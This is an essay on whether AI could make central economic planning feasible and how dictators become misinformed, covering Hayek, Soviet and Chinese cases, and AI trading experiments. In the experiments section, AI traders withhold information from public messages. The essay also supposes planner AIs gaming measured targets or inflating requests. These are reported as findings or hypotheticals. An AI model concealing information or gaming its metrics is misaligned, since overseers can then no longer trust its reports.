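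Glushkov's network never ran and Cybersyn barely did, so neither shows whether planning by computer works. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later argued that modern computers could plan an economy in detail, in physical units and hours of labor. Fernández Salguero points out that their argument answers the objection that the calculations are too hard, but that factories could still send in false data.

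### Moving local knowledge to the center

The newer argument is that AI could also collect the facts. The fullest version comes from the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter. They think AI can increasingly record and send elsewhere the local knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay with the person on the spot. Cameras and sensors can pick up what a skilled worker sees, and a model trained on experts' work can learn habits that the experts never put into words. AI can also process far more of this material than a human head office could.

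Their model compares two arrangements for a chain of shops. If headquarters owns the shops, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. If the managers own the shops, they have a stronger reason to make that effort, because a manager who falls out with headquarters still has a business. On her own she can realize a fraction α of what her effort would be worth in partnership with headquarters. As long as her knowledge cannot leave her head, the managers should own the shops. Once it can, central ownership is certain to be better if

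λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of shops and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. Take ten shops and an α of one-half. If headquarters can keep track of five, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 3.2. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, 1.6 is enough.

Some companies have already centralized decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there decided what each store would stock. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

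These examples show that a head office can run thousands of shops well, but they are weaker evidence that it could run an economy. Walmart buys at market prices, sees what its competitors charge, and loses money if it misjudges its customers. Mises had already accepted that a state firm could cope under those conditions.

Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the Financial Times, suggests that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time (extract reproduced in INDEP, *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2026). He thinks AI might predict people's wants and productive capacities better than prices could ever summarize them.

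The economist Daron Acemoglu considered this idea in 2023 on Project Syndicate and rejected it. He doubts that AI could do everything a market does, and would worry about the concentration of power if it could. But he thinks AI weakens Hayek's case in another way, because Hayek assumed that markets keep information dispersed, while the companies that build large AI models collect it in one place. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), an article from a Dutch pension manager, describes a possible future in which a single AI company controls much of production and works closely with the government, which would be close to central planning even though nobody had abolished the market.

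### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Other economists think even perfect data collection would not make central planning work. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that computing power cannot replace the discoveries people make by competing in a market. When a company launches a product, it learns whether people will pay for it. Nobody has that information before the launch, so no database could contain it.

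The Cosmos essay gives the Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys in the 1970s found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, a Sony co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman in 1979 over his colleagues' objections. Having the product on the market helped create the demand that the surveys had not found.

This is a difficulty for planning from past data, but the Walkman is an odd argument against hierarchy, because Morita was near the top of a large company and overruled the people below him. A planner could also back a hunch against the surveys, or use AI to test a hundred designs in a hundred towns. It is harder to decide afterward which trials should get more money and which to abandon. In a market, an inventor whom one company turns down can go to another, and a company that backs too many failures runs out of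 money. If the state is the only source of funds, one refusal can end a good project, and powerful supporters can keep a bad one subsidized for years.

A related objection is that an AI planner would have no new data to learn from. *Crisis without Collapse* points out that the data are mostly records of people choosing what to buy and sell when their money was limited. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a hostile reply to Sandbu, argues that those transactions, and the data they produce, would stop if AI decided who gets what.

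How serious this is depends on which markets the planner abolishes. Lange and McAllester both keep the market in consumer goods, so purchases would still show what people like. The loss is greater among producers, because a supplier who offers to make a part for less reveals a cost that nobody else knew.

Electricity markets show how much a computer can plan when producers and buyers still make offers. In the United States, according to Streetwise Professor, grid operators collect offers from power producers and bids from buyers for each place and hour, sometimes for every five minutes, and an algorithm then decides which plants will run. This is close to what Lange had in mind, but the numbers come from market participants with money at stake, and the product hardly changes from year to year.

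Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026, makes Hayek's case from inside the AI industry, arguing that more intelligence would not make planning work. It accepts two exceptions, chess and mathematics, where AI advances without human participation because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. A chef working on a new recipe has neither a fixed goal nor all the relevant information. Thinking Machines sells models that customers can adapt with their own knowledge, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The distinction is still useful because it suggests that AI could most easily plan the parts of an economy that most resemble chess, such as a power grid rather than a restaurant.

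Machines can also learn more than they once could. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of unspoken knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos essay replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager senses that a borrower is hiding something because she knows him and the town and will suffer if she is wrong. That difference may last, but people once had equally good reasons to think machines could not learn to drive. Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* defends planning on these lines and argues that advances in technology change what is feasible.

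### Experiments with AI traders and simulated planners

Fernández Salguero's simulation, published in June 2026, is the most direct comparison of a planner with a market. It creates artificial economies with 150 sectors and scores each system on unmet needs, inequality, poor quality, corruption and other failures. Lower scores are better. Across the ten main economies, the planner averaged 0.10, the ordinary market 0.31, and a market with extra protection against shocks 0.27. The planner had the lowest score in every economy under every set of weights.

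But the simulation's rules favored the planner. It received the full table of input needs, with errors only in its estimates of demand. The market had 140 firms for 150 sectors, and in a typical run about 41% of the sectors had no firm. New firms could not enter to fill the gap, and nobody in either system could invent a product. The planner did well, but it had most of the information Hayek said a planner could not have.

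The same study tested whether penalties could stop false reports. It simulated 1,500 claims on a common supply, first with honest reports and then with every claim inflated by between 15% and 140%. Lying made people worse off on average, which was almost inevitable because each share depended on the size of a claim relative to the average. If everyone exaggerates, the average share stays the same, but people also incur penalties. A manager who exaggerates while others are honest, like the mines in the two-good example, is in a better position, but the study did not test that case.

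Other experiments put real AI models into markets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without further instructions. In the run that counted, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard that suited his taste but was the same as one he already owned. He would have mentioned owning it if anyone had asked.

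The quality of the model also affected the price. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, fetched $65 when a stronger model sold it and $38 when a weaker one did. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested Hayek's claim that prices pool scattered knowledge. Three AI traders each received part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, then traded an asset that paid 1 if the answer was yes and nothing if it was no. In theory, rational traders would always push the price to the right answer. In the two easier versions, the typical market gave the right answer a probability close to 1. That probability fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. The hardest version required traders to reason about what others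 knew about what others knew, which people also do badly. Stronger models from early 2026 did better in all but the hardest version.

An economy of AI traders would therefore not automatically have the good prices that Hayek described. A planner could also have trouble learning from such agents. In 99% of Galanis's markets, the traders on average withheld information, and their public messages were much shorter than their private notes.

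Making everyone's information public can reduce the gains from trade. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 with ten leading models, each told to maximize its own gains. In one game, three buyers and three sellers named prices simultaneously, and a pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price. When the agents knew only how the others' values and costs ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved about 95% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 about 97%. When they knew the exact figures, the results fell to 64% and 62%.

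The extra information led the agents to demand more. If a seller can make something for 60 and knows that the buyer values it at 100, she may hold out for 95. If the buyer knows her cost, he may offer only 65. They then don't trade, even though both would gain from trading at 80. The effect varied between models and games. When two agents exchanged several resources, giving them exact figures raised Claude Sonnet 5's result from 72% to 86% of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%.

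### An economy run by machines

The strongest test of Hayek's argument is an economy in which AI systems run every factory and robots do all the work. Valuing resources would be much easier there, because the machines would record what each process uses and a planner could compute shadow prices from the records. Streetwise Professor argues that no planner could know how much leisure each person would give up for more goods. The planner would not need to know this in a fully automated economy, because nobody would work.

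An AI planner would still need to know what people want. McAllester's planner learns this from people's purchases, and he suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has tentatively suggested a different arrangement, in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources to people. A planner that stopped selling goods would need another way to learn what people want.

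A dictator could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the final demand himself. If he wants tanks, surveillance cameras and enough grain, he can put the quantities he wants into the plan without asking anybody. His subjects may be miserable, but the plan will achieve its aims. Most economists in this debate judge planning by how well it serves consumers, which is a higher standard than a totalitarian regime has to meet.

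Local knowledge about production would mostly stop being a problem for central planners. Logs would record what once only a foreman knew, such as that a machine stood idle on Thursdays. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give two reasons why even an economy of machines might leave some decisions to local machines. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and nobody can write rules for every situation in advance. Neither reason requires a market, because a central planner can own robots and still let them act on the spot.

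Hayek's point about new knowledge would still apply under full automation, because existing records can't show what a new drug will do or whether a new kind of engine will work until somebody tries it. AI could make the trials faster and cheaper, but the planner would still decide which ideas to try. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist writing for the IMF (2025), observes that Soviet planners could manage standardized production but faltered when technology became uncertain. They had no competing firms for comparison, so they could not tell which factories were doing badly. An AI planner could create competitors by running several factories in different ways, provided the ruler was willing to let some fail.

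Whether AI would solve the incentive problem depends on how people build the system. Unlike a Soviet manager, an AI manager has no bonus to protect, and if all the AI managers work toward one overall result, none of them gains by hoarding steel. But if the planner scores each factory's AI on that factory's own output, each AI again has a reason to request more than it needs. *Crisis without Collapse* describes an extreme case in which a planner rewards only what it can measure, so the best strategy is to put all effort into what is measured and none into the rest. Erdogan's agents withheld trades after the researchers had told them to pursue their own gains, which is a warning about competing AI managers but does not show how agents with a common goal would behave.

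Full automation would also remove the need for human effort, on which Harrison's explanation of the Soviet collapse depends. If robots did all the work, the regime would not have to bargain with workers or settle strikes. It would still depend on the people who design and repair the machines, until machines did that as well. For now, any ruler could automate only part of the economy and would still have to bargain with workers, who would still have reasons to lie to the planner.

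AI planning could help a regime survive even if it didn't outperform a market. A regime whose planned economy had fewer shortages than the Soviet one and less need to coerce workers would be harder to bring down, even if it invented very little. Poor innovation would matter most if the regime had rivals, who might develop better weapons or show its next leaders a richer way of life. A world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate for a long time without facing either danger.

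Better planning would not stop a ruler from choosing disastrous aims. Acemoglu points out that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s did not result from a miscalculation, because Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could.

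## How dictators come to be misinformed

Stalin knew roughly what his grain seizures were doing to Ukraine, but other dictators have made ruinous decisions without knowing the facts, or after refusing to believe them. Every government gets some bad information, but a dictator probably gets more, because most of what he hears comes from people who are afraid of him. Citizens hide their opinions of him, and officials hide problems.

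### What citizens hide

The Roman emperor Nero was prouder of playing the lyre than of anything else. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for lyre playing, and some of their envoys begged him to sing at dinner and applauded loudly. Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, uses the story to show that a dictator can make people act as if they worship him but cannot find out whether they mean it.

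The dictator's dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think and do. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

In December 1989, four days before his death, Nicolae Ceaușescu gave a speech from a balcony in Bucharest condemning unrest in the city of Timișoara. Tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the square below in 1968. This time the crowd jeered, even though party officials had assembled it, and a film of the speech shows his shock. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, think he had no idea how unpopular he was.

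*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why such collapses come as a surprise. The economist Timur Kuran argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. This is a form of preference falsification, which means saying in public what is safe instead of what one believes. Because so much dislike is hidden, a small, almost accidental growth in the opposition can bring down a government that seemed unshakeable.

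Suppose ten people all detest the government. One will protest whatever happens. Two will join once they see two people protesting, another once there are three, another once there are four, and so on up to a person who waits for nine. The first person protests alone and nobody joins him. Then one of the two people who were waiting for two protesters loses her temper with an official and decides that one is enough. She makes two protesters, which brings in a third, then a fourth, until all ten are protesting.

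All ten people opposed the ruler both on the quiet day and on the day the government fell, so a secret poll with honest answers would not have warned him. He would have needed to know how many others had to be protesting before each person would join, and they may not have known that themselves.

*Now out of Never*, Kuran's article on the revolutions of 1989, applies this to Eastern Europe. People who hid their opinions misled each other as well as their rulers, so governments that most of them despised looked invincible. This preference falsification protected the regimes for decades and then made their fall sudden. The theory is hard to test because a regime close to collapse looks the same as a secure one until a crowd gathers.

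### When ignorance is dangerous

Gehlbach and his colleagues doubt that repression always leaves a ruler less secure. Repression hides discontent, but a repressive state also has police and troops ready to deal with it. In their model, a ruler loses power only if he is unpopular, the opposition challenges him, and he has not called out his forces in advance. Neither he nor the opposition knows how popular he is, but both see some public sign, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one sometimes does too, more often where people are more afraid.

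Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks the chance is below 60%. In a mild dictatorship, an unpopular ruler might still get cheers 20% of the time. If the crowd cheers, the chance that he is popular rises to 68%, so the opposition does not challenge him and he does not need his troops.

In a harsher dictatorship, an unpopular ruler might get cheers 60% of the time. The same cheering crowd now raises the chance that he is popular to only 42%, and the opposition will risk a challenge. The ruler can pay for a mobilization he may not need, or gamble that the cheers are real. He gambles if mobilizing would cost him more than 58% of what power is worth to him.

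Under extreme terror, people cheer whether or not they are loyal, so the ruler learns almost nothing from their cheers. But he already pays the police, and calling them out adds little expense, so he survives by treating everyone as an enemy. Stalin came close to this in 1937, when his police arrested and shot people to fill regional quotas without having to know who was disloyal.

If the model is right, ignorance of public opinion is most dangerous to moderately repressive rulers, who frighten people enough to silence them but not enough to make mobilization easy. A totalitarian regime could reach this level of repression by softening under a new leader, and its misinformation would then be partly a result of succession.

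A ruler in the middle can reduce the danger by holding an election that he might lose. Rigging it completely would persuade nobody. In the example above, his best design lets him win whenever he is popular and about 48% of the time when he is not. A victory then raises the chance that he is popular to 60%, just enough to deter the opposition, and his chance of surviving without troops rises from 42% to 69%. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both lost votes of this kind and had to step down. Ceaușescu's elections offered voters only one approved list, so nobody could learn from the results how popular he was.

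In the model, troops always succeed once the ruler calls them out. In Romania the army had already fired on protesters before it changed sides, so Ceaușescu's ignorance alone did not bring him down.

### Why a ruler might want weak advisers

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, published in March 2026, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a ruler may prefer not to hire the ablest advisers he can find, even though they might give him better information. They call the result "degenerate autocracy," a stage at which a dictatorship becomes more repressive and worse at making decisions.

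In each period of the model, the ruler is vulnerable with probability q and otherwise safe, but he cannot tell which. He can follow a safe policy, such as keeping extra troops in the capital, which costs him C, or a risky policy, which costs nothing. He loses power only if he is vulnerable and chooses the risky policy.

The ruler hires an adviser to find out whether he is vulnerable. The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, and ranges from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1. The adviser then reports that the ruler is either safe or in danger.

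Suppose q is 0.2. An adviser with θ = 0.9 sees signs of danger in 26% of periods. The danger is real in 18% and a false alarm in the other 8%, so when he sees such signs he is 69% sure that the ruler is vulnerable. An adviser with θ = 0.6 sees signs of danger in 44% of periods, but 32% are false alarms, so he is only 27% sure. In general, the adviser's confidence is

qθ / (qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ))

An adviser who sees danger can warn the ruler, who then plays safe, survives, and pays him a wage w. Or he can lie and say that all is well. If the ruler really is vulnerable, he falls, and the opposition gives the adviser a reward R. If it was a false alarm, the ruler survives, discovers the lie, and imposes a punishment π. Lying pays when

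R > w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

If the wage is 1 and the punishment is 5, the abler adviser will lie for any reward above 3.7, while the weaker one needs more than 17. The weaker adviser needs a larger reward because he cannot be as confident that the ruler will fall, not because he is more honest.

The ruler does not know how much the opposition is offering. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the offer exceeds 3.7 and a 5% chance that it exceeds 17.

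| | Abler adviser (θ = 0.9) | Weaker adviser (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser misses the danger honestly | 2% of periods | 8% |
| Adviser sees the danger and conceals it | 12.6% | 0.6% |
| Ruler loses power | 14.6% | 8.6% |
| Ruler pays for the safe policy | 7.8% | 41.8% |
| Average cost per period if losing office costs 3C | 0.52C | 0.68C |
| Average cost per period if losing office costs 6C | 0.95C | 0.93C |

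If advisers were always honest, an abler one would be better for the ruler in every respect. When betrayal is possible, he faces a loyalty-competence trade-off between able subordinates who could betray him and weaker ones who are safer. He should hire the abler adviser if losing office would be only three times as bad for him as a period of precautions, but the weaker one if it would be six times as bad.

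Past repression makes losing office more dangerous for a ruler. After each struggle for power in the model, the winner decides whether to kill the loser. Killing him may bring a period without a challenger, but it also gives the winner a permanent reputation for killing rivals. Anyone who later overthrows him will want him dead, for fear of what he would do if he came back. Since he can expect no mercy, he has no reason to spare his next rival. A ruler who might have retired after a defeat now expects to die, so he replaces able advisers with weaker ones.

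The model always allows an outcome in which every winner kills the loser, because a ruler who expects to be killed anyway gains nothing from mercy. Under some conditions it also allows a peaceful outcome, in which losers live and may return to power. Egorov and Sonin note that 17 of Mexico's 54 nineteenth-century leaders held office more than once. Deng Xiaoping also returned to power after losing it.

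A council may help because it is harder for several advisers to coordinate a betrayal than for one to commit it, so the ruler can risk appointing abler people. An able adviser whom nobody could bribe would remove the trade-off between ability and loyalty, which is one attraction of AI advisers.

The model explains why a frightened ruler hires weak advisers better than it explains why he then makes a fatal mistake. In the equations, he chooses a weaker adviser because this lowers his chance of losing power, and the main drawback is that he takes needless precautions. Egorov and Sonin link this choice to disaster informally, outside the equations. They argue that the same advisers also help him decide about wars and harvests, where betrayal is not the issue and their incompetence has no offsetting benefit.

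### Evidence that rulers choose loyalty

Egorov and Sonin cite five studies as confirmation that the trade-off exists in practice. In one of them, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) studied the careers of Chinese provincial leaders and found that good performance improved a leader's chances of promotion more if he had connections to someone at the top. This suggests that a ruler can risk promoting able people if he has some other reason to trust them.

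There is also evidence that dictators' policies get worse toward the end of their rule, as the model predicts. But this could have other causes. An old ruler may be ill or stubborn, and many political scientists think dictators gradually free themselves from colleagues who could once have stopped them.

The model was designed to explain Vladimir Putin, so although his record fits it well, it needs testing on other rulers. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, Egorov describes Putin's economic policies in his first term as relatively sound. Putin later gave high office to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and before he invaded Ukraine in 2022 he ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the war.

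Francisco Franco looks like an exception, because he brought in able economic reformers in the late 1950s, two decades into his rule. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression in Spain had already fallen sharply by then. In their model, this would have given Franco less to fear from losing office, so he could more easily tolerate able subordinates.

### Grain reports and famine in China

The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was Mao's attempt to industrialize China rapidly. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the accompanying famine, most of them in the countryside. The government later blamed local officials, who had exaggerated their harvests and so caused it to take too much grain.

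Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that false reports were only part of the cause of the famine. They estimate that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of about 2,300 calories a day left, when about 800 would have kept them alive. The countryside as a whole had enough food, so the deaths depended on how it was distributed. Death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years.

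Meng and colleagues attribute this pattern to grain quotas fixed in advance. The government took a larger share from productive regions and based its targets on past harvests, often from two or more years earlier, so the quota stayed the same if a harvest failed.

They illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. The government takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B to feed the city. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tons. The government still takes 106 and 29, which leaves A with 94 tons and B with 107. The more productive region starves even though the country has grown enough for everyone.

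To measure how much this mattered, they compared death rates across provinces from 1954 to 1964 with the gap between the harvest the government would have expected and the actual harvest. They did not trust the official harvest figures from these years, so they estimated production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They concluded that the inflexible quotas explain 32% to 43% of the famine deaths.

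False reports may also have caused deaths, though Meng and colleagues do not estimate how many. If officials had exaggerated earlier harvests and nobody corrected the figures, the next quotas would have been too high. Officials also understated harvests, hiding grain so that their villages could keep it. Fixed quotas gave them less reason to lie, since the government took the same amount whatever they reported. So distrust of local reports may have helped preserve a system that could not respond when the harvest failed.

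Mao had also damaged his own sources of information. A political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who would have projected the 1959 harvest, and he and his followers refused to believe local leaders who reported low production. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, raised the possibility of famine at a leadership meeting in Lushan. He is the only senior leader known to have done so. Others replied that if output had fallen, the cause was lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao dismissed Peng, and the government took a larger share of the harvest than it had the year before.

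Peng's warning came months before the deadliest part of the famine, so by then the problem was no longer a lack of information. Stronger advisers would have helped only if Mao had been willing to listen, and his treatment of Peng gave everyone else a reason to keep quiet.

The government did eventually learn, but it began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after much of the dying was over. It sent large amounts of grain to the countryside in 1961 and cut its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Mao nearly lost his dominance within the Party because of the famine, but the Party kept power.

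### Inflated growth statistics

Modern dictatorships also exaggerate their successes, and satellites let researchers estimate by how much. Places with more economic activity usually give off more light at night, and a government cannot easily fake that light. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared night lights with official growth figures.

According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, the data covered 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that they overstated annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52% over 21 years would be reported to have grown by 75%.

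Differences in economic structure and level of development could affect how autocracies use light, but they do not explain the gap. In an early version of the study, Martinez also found that the gap is wider when governments have more to gain from lying, such as in years of low growth and before elections.

Governments publish these figures, and a ruler who deceives the public may privately have more accurate ones. Premier Li Keqiang reportedly admitted that China's GDP figures were unreliable. Martinez's results therefore measure how much autocracies mislead other people, and only suggest how much they mislead their own leaders.

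A government that punishes officials for unwelcome numbers will find it hard to keep accurate ones for its own use. When the 1937 Soviet census counted fewer people than Stalin wanted, he had the officials in charge executed, which gave those who ran the next census a strong reason to report a larger population.

### Wars begun on bad advice

Wars are the most plausible way for misinformation to destroy a regime. Egorov and Sonin list several that rulers entered with little need and that ended in disaster for them. Nicholas II took Russia into the First World War and lost his empire and his life. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military junta, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost to Britain, and fell from power. The junta fell soon after. Egorov and Sonin blame these disasters on advisers who failed to warn their rulers of the likely consequences, rather than on traitors.

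Among totalitarian rulers, Hitler is the most important case. He attacked the Soviet Union before defeating Britain, then declared war on the United States before defeating the Soviet Union. Egorov and Sonin argue that these decisions made the war unwinnable by the end of 1941.

Bad information certainly contributed. In August 1941 Franz Halder, the chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Halder was an experienced professional, and many of his colleagues had shared his confidence. They were wrong about the enemy, but there is little sign that they hid the truth from Hitler out of fear.

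Hitler did later choose loyalty over competence. Sonin writes in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013) that in the last months of the war Hitler replaced professional commanders with men who had helped him found the Nazi Party. This fits the model well, since German officers had tried to kill him in July 1944 and he could expect no mercy if he lost. But he had been losing the war for well over a year by then, so the trade-off helps explain how he ran the end of the war but not why he attacked the Soviet Union.

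It is also unclear whether accurate information would have stopped Hitler. He had written about conquering land in the east since the 1920s, and he might have accepted worse odds than he thought he faced. A ruler's aims and his information can each lead to a bad decision, and their effects are hard to separate afterward.

Stalin made the opposite mistake in the same month, dismissing repeated warnings that Germany was about to attack, and his army suffered enormous losses. Several former heads of his military intelligence had been shot in the purges, so their successors had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. His regime survived because the country had enough land, people and factories to recover, and allies to help.

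Democracies also go to war on bad information. Egorov and Sonin cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was based partly on a drastic underestimate of what would follow. That war did not threaten the stability of the American government.

### Misinformation without the three weaknesses

A ruler whose enforcers never refused an order would have little to fear from a sudden uprising, because troops could clear the streets even if they arrived late. He would not need to know what his subjects thought. Citizens who hide their opinions are therefore a danger to a ruler mostly when his enforcers might disobey.

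An adviser who conceals a plot is harder to classify, because he has not refused an order. But the plotters still need someone to arrest or kill the ruler. If every soldier and guard obeyed only the ruler, most conspiracies would fail even if his advisers hid them.

The three weaknesses do not cover disastrous wars such as Hitler's. Fixing those weaknesses could make this danger worse, since a ruler who never died would have more time to start a war he could not win. If Egorov and Sonin are right, he would also be getting worse advice by then.

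A world government would have no foreign enemy to misjudge. It could still cause a famine by believing false harvest reports or rejecting true ones, but the famine might not end its rule. The Chinese Communist Party survived one that killed at least 16.5 million of its subjects.

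## Whether AI would give dictators accurate information

A dictator who cannot trust frightened officials could replace some of them with sensors and AI advisers, which have no careers to lose and cannot be imprisoned. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* that AI could turn centralized information from a weakness of dictatorships into a strength. Twentieth-century regimes tried to bring all information to one place but could not process it. AI can process far more, and machine learning works better with more data, so a government that collected everything might outperform one that left information scattered.

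Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagree in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), and Farrell summarizes their argument in a later blog post, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). When a number affects officials' careers, they manipulate it, and a model trained on that number learns the manipulation too. A model's biases can also reinforce themselves. If it sends more police to one district, they will find more crime there, which seems to confirm that the model was right. In a democracy, a journalist or an opposition politician may expose the mistake, but in a dictatorship few people dare to. Farrell admits that the 2022 article's claims were plausible but untested.

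Researchers have since tested parts of both arguments. The results depend on what the ruler wants to know.

### Air pollution readings

China's central government suspected cities of tampering with their air pollution readings, so it replaced officials' reports with automated monitoring, starting on different days in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the change. Reported PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the air itself had not changed, cities had been reporting 100 units for every 135 in the air, leaving out about a quarter of the pollution.

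Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis and got the same results, including when they used other weather data. They also checked satellite measurements, which local officials could not alter and which should have detected any real rise in pollution on the day of the change. The measurements showed no jump in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it.

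The false readings had misled the public as well as the government. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%.

At the end of 2015 the environment ministry hired six companies to run the monitoring stations. Local governments then found another way to influence the readings, by giving other business to the companies that monitored them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that the chance of a city signing a contract with its own monitoring company rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. Local officials' hopes of promotion drove the increase.

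After a city signed such a contract, its reported level of even smaller particles (PM2.5) fell by 6%, but satellite measurements did not change. Compared with factories farther away, those near the stations also became 44% less likely to be penalized for air pollution, presumably because the city no longer needed clean air around the monitors to get a good reading.

Automation therefore removed much of the false reporting, but some returned. The later distortion looks much smaller, although the 35% and the 6% are not strictly comparable because the two studies measured different pollutants. It was also easy to detect by comparing station readings with satellite data, which a central government could do routinely.

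Neither study tested AI, but an AI system would need instruments like these. They work best for physical things a ruler can measure in more than one way. Mao had to ask officials how much grain their districts had grown, whereas a ruler today could estimate a harvest from satellite images. He would still need honest people to run the satellites, but far fewer than the village and county officials who reported harvests in 1959.

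### What people write under censorship

Opinions are harder to measure, because people hide them from a government that punishes dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a government represses people, the less useful information it has for training its AI. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

According to Farrell's description of the study, Yang collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. He used a real model from a Chinese social media company to score how politically sensitive the posts were, then tested how well AI could learn to censor. The AI's accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises.

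Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts would criticize the government if people felt free to write, half of them harshly. Under censorship, only ten of every 10,000 posts are critical, and all ten are mild. Increasing a model's training data from 10,000 posts to 10 million would raise the number of mild complaints from ten to 10,000, but the data would still contain no harsh ones. If a crisis made people angry enough to speak openly, they would use language that was missing from the training data at either size.

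This is roughly what happened in Yang's simulations. Adding censored posts barely improved the model, but adding posts from Chinese-speaking Twitter users improved it significantly. This is evidence against Harari's view that collecting more data gives a central government an advantage, at least when the people producing the data fear that government.

It also means that censors benefit from free speech abroad. One reader of Farrell's post recalled an old joke in which communism conquers the world, but the Soviets leave Finland capitalist so they can find out what goods cost. A totalitarian world government would have no free country left to learn from. It could train its AI on writing from freer times, but that writing would gradually become a worse guide to what living people thought.

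Even while free countries exist, their data have limits. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) writes that people in China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on foreign platforms, so censorship there still relies on people to judge ambiguous posts. He adds that censors can catch up quickly. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of this spiked on Chinese platforms before officials suppressed it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality, but the colleague never received it.

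In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. This may be too pessimistic about technology. A modern language model learns from text from around the world, so it has some of the uncensored examples that the Weibo data lacked. It can also use context to guess what an unfamiliar phrase means, but it cannot learn about a complaint that nobody has expressed.

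Yang tested whether AI could censor posts, not whether it could measure how many people are unhappy. Governments have other sources of information about discontent, such as the secret opinion polls and petition systems Farrell mentions. They could also read private messages, track what people buy, or study what they tell chatbots. People may be more honest in private, at least until others get into trouble for what they wrote.

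AI might also make a government less dependent on informers, who have their own reasons to lie. The political scientist Molly Roberts suggested this in an interview with Rory Truex (*Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*). Her colleague Jennifer Pan was less sure that AI would make monitoring cheaper, because it also produces huge amounts of new text that the government must sort through.

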